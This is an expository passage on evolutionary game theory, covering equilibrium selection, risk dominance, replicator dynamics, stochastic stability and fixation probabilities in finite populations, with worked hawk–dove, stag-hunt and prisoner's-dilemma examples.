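Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not select the convention when the roles carry equal payoffs. It treats a player who may be an owner or an intruder as two agents, one for each role. Animal 1's owner agent only faces animal 2's intruder agent, so the two form what van Damme calls a cell, a group of agents whose incentives don't depend on anyone outside it. The theory solves each cell separately, and each cell is the original hawk–dove game. The solution doesn't depend on the names "owner" and "intruder", just as it didn't depend on "left" and "right" in the matching game, so it is again the mixture.

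The theory therefore selects the mixture, which Bourgeois can invade and which gives a payoff of 2/3, compared with 1 under either convention. Evolutionary stability rules out the mixture but does not determine which convention will replace it. That depends on where the population starts.

The tie between the conventions breaks if the prize is worth more to one side, as it did earlier with prizes of 2.1 and 2. Let it be worth V₁ to the owner and V₂ to the intruder, both below C. A hawk again loses half its own prize by switching, and a dove half the difference between C and its own prize, so the Nash products are

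- owner hawk, intruder dove: V₁(C − V₂)/4
- owner dove, intruder hawk: V₂(C − V₁)/4

and the difference between them is C(V₁ − V₂)/4. The convention in which the side that values the prize more plays hawk is therefore risk-dominant. Neither convention payoff-dominates the other, so it is also Harsanyi and Selten's solution, and both criteria now drop the mixture.

Suppose that the owner knows the territory and values it at 3, while the intruder values it at 2. With C = 6 the products are 3 and 1.5, and the solution is that owners fight and intruders leave. The mixed equilibrium still exists, but in it the animal that values the territory more oddly fights for it less often. Each side must keep the other indifferent, so owners play hawk with probability V₂/C = 1/3 and intruders with probability V₁/C = 1/2.

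Both conventions are still ESSs, as in the stag hunt, and risk dominance again favours the one that more starting points lead to. The replicator equations have a dividing curve,

x²(1 − x)⁴ = (1024/729) y³(1 − y)³

which runs through the mixture and separates the two basins of attraction. About 62 per cent of all starting points lie on the side from which owners become the hawks.

Differences in strength have a similar effect. The Helsinki notes examine when giving way could be an ESS for the stronger animal, which wins an escalated fight with probability r. For V = 2 and C = 6, it is an ESS whenever r is below 3/4, because a stronger animal that fights back against a hawk then gets a negative average payoff of 2r − 6(1 − r) = 8r − 6. Risk dominance favours the opposite convention as soon as r is above 1/2, since the Nash product is 8r − 2 if the stronger animal is the hawk and 6 − 8r if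 the weaker one is.

### Battle of the sexes

Two people want to spend the evening together, but they prefer different events. Each gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different events.

| | Player 2 goes to event 1 | Player 2 goes to event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to event 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to event 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

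Meeting at either event is a strict equilibrium. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 goes to event 1 with probability q, where 3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4. Similarly, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 goes to event 1 with probability 3/4. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore goes to their own favourite event with probability 3/4. They fail to meet with probability 5/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the other's favourite event.

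The game becomes symmetric if the strategies are "insist" (go to your own favourite) and "yield" (go to the other's). In the usual notation a = 0, b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0, so this is an anti-coordination game with w(x) = 3 − 4x. In a single population without roles, the mixture in which three quarters insist would be an ESS. With two roles it is a saddle with eigenvalues 3/4 and −3/4.

A player who deviates alone from either meeting loses that meeting's payoff, so the Nash products are 3 × 1 and 1 × 3. They tie, and Harsanyi and Selten again select the mixture. The tracing procedure starts from the belief that the opponent is equally likely to go to either event. Against such an opponent, insisting earns 1.5 on average and yielding earns 0.5, so both players plan to insist, which would give them nothing. Both want to switch when t, the weight on the opponent's actual plan, reaches 1/2. On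 the symmetric path from there, each yields with probability

1/2 − 1/(4t)

which rises from 0 at t = 1/2 to 1/4 at t = 1.

The pair of best replies to half-and-half beliefs is thus not an equilibrium, and Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, treats this as a defect of risk dominance. Lahiri defines risk dominance separately for each player's actions. An action is risk-dominant for a player if it is the better reply with probability above one half when all of the opponent's mixing probabilities are considered equally likely. Event 1 is then risk-dominant for player 1 and event 2 for player 2, so both players insist if each takes the risk-dominant action.

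Lahiri's amendment lets a player believe that the opponent is strongly biased. The player still spreads belief evenly within each half of the range from 0 to 1, but can give the two halves different weights. Let f be the density on the lower half and 2 − f the density on the upper half, so that f = 1 gives the uniform distribution. Suppose that the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0. Player 2 prefers event 1 only if player 1 goes there with probability above 2/3. The chance that player 1's probability is below that is

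f/2 + (2/3 − 1/2)(2 − f) = (1 + f)/3

which is less than one half if f is below 1/2. So if player 2 is more than 75 per cent sure that player 1 leans towards event 1, event 1 becomes the risk-dominant action for player 2 as well. Player 1 keeps uniform beliefs, and the two meet there.

With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, the amendment just fails. The threshold is then 3/4 and the corresponding chance is 1/2 + f/4, which is above one half for every positive f. In general, the amendment works only if the player who gives way gets more than a third of the payoff they would get at their own favourite equilibrium.

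Even where the argument works, it relies on an asymmetry from outside the game. If player 1 is just as sure that player 2 is biased, both yield, and each goes to the event the other prefers, so they don't meet. Lahiri's uneven beliefs work like ownership among animals, since both determine which player gives way. Harsanyi and Selten's own relation doesn't favor both players insisting either, because it ranks the two meetings equally.

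### Matching pennies

A game with separate roles may have no strict equilibrium. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Whatever the outcome, one player would have done better by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half. Harsanyi and Selten have to select this equilibrium, because they always select a Nash equilibrium. Risk dominance does not apply, because there are no strict equilibria to compare. By Selten's theorem, the game has no ESS.

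Let x and y be the shares of heads in the two populations. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

The eigenvalues at the mixture are i and −i, so nearby populations circle it, taking about 6.3 units of time per lap. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path, so the paths are closed loops that neither approach the mixture nor drift away from it. The average over a full lap still equals the mixture. The log-odds of heads in population 1 change at a rate of 4y − 2 and return to their starting value after each lap, so y must average 1/2, and the same argument applies to x.

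The population can change more erratically if each individual carries a plan for both roles. In *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) studied games with two roles and two alternatives in each. In some of these games, they found that the population can move from near one rest point to near the next in a highly unpredictable way. They relate such games to conflicts over ownership and parental investment.

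When all contests are between two populations with two strategies each, a mixed equilibrium is always a saddle or a centre, the type of rest point that paths circle. Song, Duong and Han (2026) prove this in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* for payoffs drawn at random from a normal distribution, and show that a mixed equilibrium exists with probability 1/4. It is a saddle if the two sides respond to each other in the same way, as in hawk–dove, where more hawks on either side favour doves on the other. It is a centre if one side does better by matching the other's strategy and the other does better by mismatching, as in matching pennies. With payoffs drawn independently, the two types are equally likely.

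When Song and colleagues also allow contests within each population, a mixed equilibrium exists in about 22 per cent of games and is stable in a quarter of those. If all contests take place within populations, it exists in a quarter of games, the same as when none do, and is again stable in a quarter of those. The probability that a mixed equilibrium exists therefore does not show whether a population would stay there. Their eigenvalue formula also gives the two values above for hawk–dove with a share κ of mixed contests.

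### Weaker definitions of stability

Because the theorem rules out all mixed ESSs, theorists have looked for definitions that allow some of them. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions, which differ in what they require of residents facing mutants in the two populations.

| Residents must do better than mutants | Hawk–dove mixture | Matching-pennies mixture |
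|---|---|---|
| in both populations | Fails | Fails |
| in total, adding up the two populations | Fails | Fails |
| in at least one population, even if only one has mutants | Fails | Fails |
| in at least one population, when both have mutants | Fails | Passes |

The requirement in the last row, which Hofbauer and Sigmund use in their concept of a Nash–Pareto pair, allows mixtures because it ignores mutants that appear in only one population, which always tie with the residents. In matching pennies, player 2's mutants lose whatever player 1's mutants gain, so they cannot both do better than the residents. In hawk–dove, both gain if the owners' mutants are more hawkish than the mixture and the intruders' mutants are less hawkish. The relaxed definition therefore admits the mixture in matching pennies, which paths circle, but not the one in hawk–dove, which paths leave.

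Whether the matching-pennies mixture attracts populations depends on the equation of motion. Schlag uses two versions of the replicator dynamics for two populations, one from Taylor and one from Maynard Smith. The equations above follow Taylor. Maynard Smith's version also divides each population's rate of change by its average payoff, after adding a constant k to keep payoffs positive. In matching pennies the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) then grows at a proportional rate of

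4P²/(k² − P²)

where P is population 1's current average payoff before the constant. Since the product is largest at the mixture, the loops become spirals that wind into it. The population that is winning has the higher average payoff and so adapts more slowly, which dampens the cycle. Dubey and colleagues accept that the replicator equation they use never makes a mixed ESS attractive, and defend the weaker definition on the ground that other dynamics can. But dividing by positive numbers changes only the speed of each population, not the direction in which it moves, so the hawk–dove mixture remains a saddle.

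*Evolution and mixed strategies* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) contrasts Selten's theorem with Harsanyi's argument about private payoff disturbances. Harsanyi's argument implies that every mixed equilibrium is close to a strict equilibrium, and so to an ESS, of a game with slightly different payoffs.

Such disturbances give the mixed equilibrium little protection in hawk–dove. Suppose that each animal's taste for fighting adds between −0.2 and 0.1 to its payoff from hawk, with all values equally likely. If opponents play hawk a third of the time, the third of animals with a positive taste play hawk, and practically every animal strictly prefers what it does. If the hawk share among intruders then rises by one percentage point, owners' payoff from hawk falls by 0.03, and their best replies lower their own hawk share by ten points. This raises intruders' payoff from hawk by 0.3, enough to make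 every intruder play hawk. The disturbed equilibrium is strict, so a lone deviant loses, but a small shift in a whole population's hawk share is enough to move play away from it.

### Animals and people who learn from a few trials

Every argument against the mixture so far assumes that the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads. But people who rely on a few experiences may choose the strategy that earns less on average. In *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, Arigapudi and Heller (2025) show that two populations of such people often converge to a mixed state rather than a pure convention.

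Let the cost of injury in the running example be 5 instead of 6, so that two hawks get −1.5 each and the mixed equilibrium is V/C = 0.4. Each new owner or intruder looks at two contests in which someone in the same role played hawk and two in which someone in that role played dove, then adopts the strategy with the higher total payoff.

- If both opponents of the hawks were doves, the hawks' total is 4, and the newcomer plays hawk.
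- If one opponent was a hawk and the other a dove, the hawks' total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The newcomer plays hawk only if the doves in the sample both met hawks and got nothing.
- If both opponents were hawks, the hawks' total is −3, and the newcomer plays dove.

If a share y of the other side plays hawk, the share of newcomers who choose hawk is therefore

(1 − y)² + 2y(1 − y) × y²

This equals y at about 0.42, which is a rest point for both populations. If the share of hawks on the other side falls by one percentage point, the share among newcomers rises by only about 0.7 points. A small difference between the two sides therefore shrinks from one group of newcomers to the next, whereas it would grow under the replicator equations.

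The pure conventions, by contrast, lose their stability. Suppose that nearly all owners play hawk and nearly all intruders play dove, but one owner in 100 has become a dove. About 2 per cent of new intruders see a hawk in their role who met a dove owner and got 2. Hawk's total of 0.5 beats dove's total of 0, so these newcomers play hawk. In the same way, about 2 per cent of new owners become doves for every 1 per cent of intruders who play hawk. Exceptions on each side produce about twice as many on the other, so the convention breaks down.

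The result depends on payoffs and sample sizes. When C is 6, a hawk that meets one hawk and one dove gets a total of 2 − 2 = 0, the same total as two doves that both meet hawks. The mixed state is then stable if newcomers break the tie in favour of hawk and unstable if they break it in favour of dove. In the 2021 working paper, Arigapudi and colleagues also study people who see what a few opponents did, know the payoffs, and choose the best reply to that sample. Mixing can be stable under this rule too, but for a narrower range of payoffs. They argue that such limited information is plausible when buyers and sellers bargain over a house, since neither side always gives way and bargaining often fails.

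With sampling, the population rests at a hawk share of 0.42, close to but not at the 0.4 equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten select. At 0.42, a newcomer with full information would strictly prefer dove.

Coordination games can behave in a similar way. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) proves that many coordination games can have a stable mixed state if some people rely on a few anecdotes about how opponents behave while others have accurate information.

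## Small populations with random mutation

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. In a group of ten or twenty, a few mistakes or lucky births can move the population from one equilibrium to another, so no state is permanent if mutations keep occurring. Theorists therefore ask how much time a population spends in each state. Their answers often depend on the risk-dominance inequality, even in games where neither all-A nor all-B is an equilibrium.

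### Counting the mutations needed to leave a state

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a fixed number of players who revise their strategies each period. The strategy that earns more gains players, but each player also has a small probability ε of mutating, which means switching regardless of payoffs.

Take a village of ten hunters with the stag-hunt payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, in which everyone plays against each of the other nine. If j of them hunt stag, a stag hunter earns more than a hare hunter by

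(3j − 22)/9

This is positive only if j is at least 8. Suppose all ten then switch to whichever strategy earned more. A village that hunts stag turns to hare if three hunters mutate in the same period, because the remaining seven are too few. A village that hunts hare turns to stag only if eight mutate. For small ε the probabilities of these events are about 120ε³ and 45ε⁸, where 120 and 45 are the numbers of ways to choose three and eight hunters from ten. If ε is 1 per cent, the village abandons stag about once in 8,000 periods and hare about once in 200 trillion.

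Over a long enough time, the village is therefore almost always hunting hare. In 1990, Foster and Young called a state stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mutation probability goes to zero. In a coordination game with N players, leaving all-A takes about (1 − x*)N mutations and leaving all-B about x*N. The state that takes more mutations to leave has the larger basin of attraction, so it is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

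Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result with players who know less. Each sees an incomplete record of what others did, plays the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time. In two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, that equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, according to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008).

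The argument depends on mutations being equally likely in every state. Suppose instead that the ten hunters are more careful when they are doing well, and mutate with probability ε³ in the all-stag state and ε in the all-hare state. The probability of leaving the all-stag state is then about 120ε⁹. For small ε, this is less than the probability of leaving the all-hare state, about 45ε⁸, so the all-stag state becomes stochastically stable. Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that, with suitably chosen mutation rates, any state that is stable without mutation can be the one selected.

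Long waiting times are a more practical difficulty. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, give an example with 100 players, a mutation probability of 0.001 and a risk-dominant strategy that is the best reply once 33 opponents use it. The population takes about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods on average to switch to that strategy. Halving the mutation probability multiplies the wait by more than eight billion. For a population of this size, the starting point matters far more than stochastic stability does.

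If the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, the outcome of the same kind of model depends on how fast players adjust. In a population of ten animals with the hawk–dove payoffs −2, 2, 0 and 1, hawks earn more than doves when there are four hawks or fewer, and less when there are five or more. If one animal at a time changes strategy, one mutation is enough to move the population away from all hawks or all doves, and selection then takes it to four or five hawks. Returning to all hawks or all doves takes several mutations, so the mixture is stochastically stable. If all the animals switch at once, they overshoot the mixture. A single hawk earns more than the nine doves, so all the animals become hawks, and they all become doves again once a mutation produces a single dove, which earns more than the nine hawks. Leaving either state takes one mutation, so the population spends about half its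 time in each and almost none near the mixture.

### The chance that one mutant takes over

In these models, chance enters only through mutation. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, also make births and deaths random. They use Patrick Moran's process, in which one of N individuals reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Without further mutation, the population ends up all A or all B. The fixation probability of A, written ρ_A, is the chance that the descendants of one A-player among N − 1 B-players take over the whole population.

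Let f_i and g_i be the fitness of an A-player and a B-player when i individuals play A. The number of A-players changes by at most one per step, and a fall is g_i/f_i times as likely as a rise. If h_i is the chance that A takes over from i players, it follows that

h_{i+1} − h_i = (g_i/f_i)(h_i − h_{i−1})

Since h₀ is 0 and h_N is 1, all these differences add up to 1. Each of them is a multiple of the first one, h₁, which is ρ_A. Therefore

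ρ_A = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + g₁g₂/(f₁f₂) + … + g₁…g_{N−1}/(f₁…f_{N−1}))

If the two strategies are equally fit, every fraction is 1 and ρ_A is 1/N. Selection favours the replacement of B by A if ρ_A is larger than 1/N.

Nowak and colleagues use this benchmark to define an ESS for a population of size N, or ESS_N. Strategy B is an ESS_N if a single A-player has lower fitness than the B-players around it and ρ_A is below 1/N. The first requirement is close to Maynard Smith's. The second is new, and it is needed because a mutant that starts at a disadvantage may by chance become common enough to have an advantage.

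The second requirement becomes simple when selection is weak, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness. Let σ be the strength of selection and Δ_i the average payoff of A minus that of B when i individuals play A. Then g_i/f_i is about 1 − σΔ_i, and the formula becomes

1/ρ_A ≈ N − σ[(N − 1)Δ₁ + (N − 2)Δ₂ + … + Δ_{N−1}]

So A does better than a neutral mutant if the sum in brackets is positive. The early terms have the largest weights because a line of A-players that reaches any given number has to pass through all the smaller ones. With these weights, the average value of i is (N + 1)/3. Since Δ_i changes along a straight line, its weighted average is its value at that point, and the condition is

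(N − 2)a + (2N − 1)b > (N + 1)c + (2N − 4)d

In a large population, this condition tends to a + 2b > c + 2d, or equivalently w(1/3) > 0, which biologists call the one-third law. In a coordination game, it means that x* is below one third.

The one-third law is stricter than risk dominance, which only requires x* to be below one half. If x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, both A and B are ESS_N when the population is large and selection weak. In the stag hunt x* is exactly 2/3, so the two sides of the condition for a hare hunter to replace stag hunters are equal in the large-population limit. The exact condition favors hare, because with hare in the role of A the left-hand side is 8N − 7 and the right-hand side is 8N − 16. A lone hare hunter therefore has a slightly better than neutral chance of taking over at every population size, and stag is an ESS but never an ESS_N.

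### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Nowak and colleagues' main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Strategy A, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Strategy B defects in every round. The payoffs over ten rounds are as follows.

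| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You play tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| You always defect | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all ten rounds and get 30 each. When tit-for-tat meets a defector, it gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5, then both get 1 in each of the other nine. This is a coordination game with w(x) = 17x − 1, so x* is 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Both strategies are ESSs, and tit-for-tat is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In an infinite population, however, tit-for-tat cannot spread among defectors if its share starts below 1/17.

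In a population of 20, a lone tit-for-tat player gets 9 per game, while the defectors average 10.2. Three tit-for-tat players average 11.2, while the defectors average 10.6. Tit-for-tat therefore needs luck only to get from one player to three. If fitness is exp(σ × payoff) and σ = 0.01, the formula gives a lone tit-for-tat player a 6.9 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral mutant. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players has a 1.9 per cent chance of taking over.

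The one-third law holds here, since a + 2b = 48 exceeds c + 2d = 34. The exact condition under weak selection holds for N ≥ 4 but narrowly fails at N = 3, where the two sides are 75 and 76. In a population of three, each player has only two competitors, so helping another player benefits half of the competition.

Tit-for-tat is also at a disadvantage in very large populations. With σ = 0.01, a lone tit-for-tat player has a better than neutral chance of taking over in populations from 4 to a little over 9,000. In larger populations, tit-for-tat must reach about N/17 players by luck before selection favours it, and luck too rarely produces that many. Nowak and colleagues prove that, for any fixed strength of selection, the chance of replacing a strict equilibrium falls to zero as N grows. The one-third law therefore applies to large populations only if selection is weak enough for their size.

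Their comparison also covers only two strategies. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a tit-for-tat mutant among 100 defectors has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over when players sometimes make errors. But once everyone plays tit-for-tat, players who always cooperate can easily invade because they avoid long runs of retaliation after a mistake. Defectors can then invade the cooperators.

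### Two fixation probabilities and the average of a line

If mutation is very rare, each mutant's line either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. The population is then nearly always all A or all B. It leaves all-B at a rate proportional to ρ_A and all-A at a rate proportional to ρ_B, so the ratio of time spent in all-A to all-B is ρ_A/ρ_B.

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, show that this ratio is the product of all the fractions f_i/g_i from i = 1 to N − 1. With exponential fitness, each fraction is e to the power of σΔ_i, so

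ρ_A/ρ_B = e^(σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_{N−1}))

Here every Δ_i has the same weight. The average value of i is N/2, and since Δ_i follows a straight line its average is the value it would have at N/2. An A-player there meets N/2 − 1 other A-players and N/2 B-players, while a B-player meets N/2 A-players and N/2 − 1 other B-players. So A takes over more readily than B exactly when

(N − 2)a + Nb > Nc + (N − 2)d

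As N grows, the difference between N and N − 2 becomes negligible, and the condition becomes the risk-dominance inequality, a + b > c + d. The inequality therefore compares the average payoffs of A and B over all the mixtures that the population passes through during a takeover in either direction.

The table shows how three conditions come from the same line w in a large population.

| Condition | Weight on the payoff difference when i individuals play A | What must be positive |
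|---|---|---|
| A lone A-player earns more than the B-players | Only i = 1 counts | w(0) |
| A takes over more often than a neutral mutant (weak selection) | N − i | w(1/3) |
| A takes over from B more often than B from A | Equal | w(1/2) |

Mailath and colleagues also obtain the condition with N − 2 by counting mutations, because it takes fewer mutations to reach A than to leave it if A's payoff advantage begins before half the population plays A. The N − 2 appears because individuals do not play against themselves. Antal and colleagues show that if they did, the condition would be a + b > c + d at every population size.

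In small populations the correction can reverse the ranking. With N = 2 only b and c matter, since the A-player gets b and the B-player gets c. Taylor and colleagues call strategies that gain in this way spiteful, because they do well by lowering the payoffs of competitors. In one of their examples, where a, b, c and d are 3.1, 1.02, 3 and 1, A does better than B against both strategies, yet selection favours B if there are 21 individuals or fewer. Under the exact condition above, A is favoured only when N is greater than 35.

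### Hawk–dove among twenty animals

The ratio of fixation probabilities does not depend on whether the game is a coordination game, so one can also calculate it for hawk–dove. Let N be 20 and σ be 0.1, with exponential fitness. If i of the animals are hawks, the payoff difference is

Δ_i = (23 − 3i)/19

The sum of this from i = 1 to 19 is −7, so ρ_A/ρ_B is e^(−0.7), or about 0.50. With very rare mutation, the population therefore spends roughly a third of its time as 20 hawks and two thirds as 20 doves, although neither state is an equilibrium and the only ESS in an infinite population is the mixture with one third hawks. The two one-third figures match only by coincidence. With σ = 0.2, the population is all hawk only a fifth of the time.

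The fixation probabilities still show that the game favours whichever strategy is rare. A lone hawk among doves takes over with probability 5.2 per cent and a lone dove among hawks with probability 10.5 per cent, both above the neutral value of 1/N, here 5 per cent. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* uses "instability" for cases in which both probabilities exceed 1/N. In such cases the pure states are unstable, but the mixture is not.

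The midpoint value w(1/2) is −1/2 in both hawk–dove and the stag hunt. If individuals also played against themselves, the ratio of time in all-A to time in all-B would therefore be the same in both games, about 0.39 when N is 20 and σ is 0.1, although only hawk–dove has a stable mixture. Under very rare mutation, the times spent in the two pure states depend on w(1/2), not on the slope of w.

### When the mixture lasts

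This result holds only if a strategy that dies out stays absent for a long time. Antal and colleagues require a mutation probability far below 1/N², which is 1/400 for 20 animals. In hawk–dove, even a mutation probability this low is not enough if the population is large, because selection keeps returning the hawk share to one third and the mixture can last a very long time before either type dies out by chance.

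The slope of w matters again here, because a population at the mixture can lose all its hawks only by drifting against selection from one third hawks to zero. The lifetime of the mixture therefore grows roughly like e^(σNA), where A is the area under w between 0 and 1/3. For w(x) = 1 − 3x, A is 1/6. With σ = 0.1 the factor is e^(N/60), which is 1.4 for 20 animals and about 22,000 for 600. The lifetime grows about tenfold with every 138 animals added.

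Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculate how long a successful mutant takes to spread through the whole population in Moran's process with fitness proportional to payoffs. If A and B are equally fit, a lone mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) steps on average, or 380 for a population of 20. Successful A-mutants and B-mutants take the same average time, even when one is much less likely to succeed. In games with a stable mixture, this time grows exponentially with N.

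In coordination games, fixation is exponentially unlikely, but a mutant that succeeds does so quickly. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) gives a time of order N ln N. By contrast, a lone dove among many hawks has about an 18 per cent chance of eventually taking over when σ is 0.1, however large N is, but the population first spends an exponentially long time at the mixture.

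The outcome therefore depends on which quantity goes to its limit first. If the mutation probability goes to zero while N stays fixed, the population is always all hawk or all dove. If N then grows, the ratio of time spent all hawk to time spent all dove shrinks like e^(−N/20), so in the limit only all-dove remains. If N goes to infinity first, accidental extinction disappears and the population stays at one third hawks however small the mutation probability becomes. Binmore and Samuelson prove that in their own model the two orders also give different outcomes when the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, but the same outcome when there are two strict equilibria. They prefer to let N grow first, because with the reverse order a population can get stuck in a state where one strategy has died out by accident and cannot come back.

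That preference is reasonable for a large herd but not for a group of 20 with weak selection, in which the mixture lasts only briefly. Judging a given case requires comparing how long the mixture lasts with the average time until a mutant appears.

The picture also changes if individuals can mix. According to Tarnita and colleagues, when mutation is rare and selection weak, a strategy that plays A with probability p is more common than the average strategy if

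p²(a − b − c + d) + 2p(b − d) − (a + 2b − c − 2d)/3 > 0

For hawk–dove, this condition is p(2 − 3p) > 0, which holds for every hawk probability p between 0 and 2/3. The population still consists of one type at a time, but selection now favours types that play mixed strategies.

### How common each strategy is at any mutation rate

At intermediate mutation rates, the population moves among many mixed states, and neither fixation probabilities nor an ESS describes it fully. But the rule from Antal and colleagues for which strategy is more common on average still applies. Its exact form for a finite population is the inequality with N − 2, which they use a symmetry to prove for any mutation rate and any strength of selection.

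1. Suppose that the two sides of the inequality are equal. Then the advantage of A when i individuals play A is the same as the advantage of B when i individuals play B.
2. The process then looks the same after one exchanges the names of the strategies. It spends as much time with i A-players as with i B-players, so the two strategies are equally common on average.
3. Raising a or b makes every step towards A more likely and every step towards B less likely, and raising c or d does the opposite. So A is more common whenever the left-hand side is larger.

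In hawk–dove with 20 animals, doves are more common than hawks at every mutation rate. When mutation is very rare, the population is all dove more often than all hawk. When mutation is very frequent, the population stays near half and half, where doves earn slightly more. Doves are also in the majority in a large population that stays near the ESS, so the average share of doves does not show whether a population always contains both types or alternates between all dove and all hawk.

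Population size can also change which strategy is more common here. In Antal and colleagues' example, A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. This is an anti-coordination game whose ESS is two thirds A. On average, A is more common in populations of 19 or more, B is more common in populations of 17 or fewer, and the two are equally common in a population of 18.

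The proof requires payoffs from separate opponents to add up, so that Δ_i is linear in i. In games with three or more players, Δ_i can be curved. The proof also requires the probabilities that the number of A-players rises or falls to depend only on the payoff difference. The Moran process with exponential fitness satisfies this requirement. If fitness is proportional to payoffs, the probabilities depend on the payoff ratio, and the result holds only when selection is weak.

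Taylor and colleagues give an example with payoffs 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1, in which fitness equals payoff. Here a + b equals c + d, the ESS is one half A, and the inequality with N − 2 favours B at every population size. In their calculation, however, selection favours B only up to 29 individuals, favours takeover in both directions from 30 to 649, and favours A from 650 upwards. In this case the product of the fractions f_i/g_i depends on the average logarithm of fitness. This favours A because its payoffs, 1.9 and 1.1, are closer together than B's 2 and 1, and a logarithm gives extra weight to low values.

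### Models that choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium

The same effect can make a population settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the other one is risk-dominant. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, a player occasionally compares their latest payoff, which includes a random element, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, the player abandons their strategy and copies someone chosen at random, with a small chance of a mutation. Payoffs affect play only by changing the probability that a player abandons a strategy. In the long run, the population plays the strategy with the lower average logarithm of this probability, taken over all mixtures.

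In their example, an A-player never gives up if all opponents play A, and gives up with probability 0.75 if they all play B. A B-player gives up with probability 0.25 if all opponents play A and 0.5 if they all play B. Both pairs of probabilities sum to 0.75, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. But a population of N players spends (4/3)^N times as long in all-A as in all-B, which is about 3 trillion times as long for 100 players.

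The advantage remains even when B is risk-dominant. If the probabilities for A rise from 0 and 0.75 to 0.01 and 0.78, A-players give up more often than B-players when half the population plays each strategy, and x* is about 0.54. But for large N the ratio grows like e^(0.19N), and the population still settles on A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

In Mailath and colleagues' model, a population leaves an equilibrium when enough players mutate at once to carry it out of the basin of attraction, so only the width of the basin matters. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, one mutation is enough to start the population moving, but it then has to leave the basin against selection. Near all-A, A-players are rarely disappointed, so the first steps are very unlikely. Departures are still much faster than when they require dozens of simultaneous mutations. In the example of 100 players with a threshold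 of 33, the expected wait is about 300,000 periods instead of 1.7 × 10⁷².

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is also selected in Robson and Vega-Redondo's 1996 model, in which each player meets only one opponent per period. Miękisz explains the mechanism in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. Suppose that a village hunts hare and two hunters switch to stag. If they happen to meet each other, they get 4 each and the hare hunters get 2, so the others copy them. Two mutations are therefore enough to bring a village of any size to stag. For the village to return to hare, the hare hunters must earn more on average than the stag hunters. Even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter, this requires more than a fifth of the village to hunt hare.

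In a village of ten, it takes three mutations to leave stag and two to leave hare, so stag is stochastically stable. In a village of four, a single hare hunter gets 3 while the three stag hunters average 8/3, so one mutation is enough to leave stag, and hare is stochastically stable. Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant strategy is always stochastically stable if N is below (2a − b − c)/(a − c). This bound is 5 here but can be very large when a is only slightly above c.

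Miękisz also finds that if players revise one at a time and the mutation probability is small but fixed, nearly everyone again plays hare, the risk-dominant strategy, once N is large enough. With many pairs, the share of stag hunters who meet each other is close to its average, so a few lucky meetings no longer affect the comparison of payoffs. As N increases, most of the village can switch from hare to stag and back to hare. If the mutation probability then falls far enough while N stays fixed, it switches to stag again.

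## Games with three or more players

In every game so far, players meet in pairs, so the incentive function w(x) is a straight line. It crosses zero at most once, and its value at the midpoint equals its average value. When each game has three or more players, w can be a curve, and neither property has to hold. A stable mixture can then exist beside a stable pure state, and tests that all agree with risk dominance in two-player games can favour different equilibria.

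### The incentive function as a curve

Suppose that each game has n players, drawn at random from a large population in which a share x plays A. Let G_k be a player's gain from choosing A instead of B when k of the other players choose A. With three players, the two others both play A with probability x², split with probability 2x(1 − x) and both play B with probability (1 − x)², so

w(x) = G₀(1 − x)² + 2G₁x(1 − x) + G₂x²

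For larger n, w is again the average of the gains Gₖ, each weighted by the probability that exactly k of the other n − 1 players play A. With two players, G₀ is b − d and G₁ is a − c, so w is the same straight line as before.

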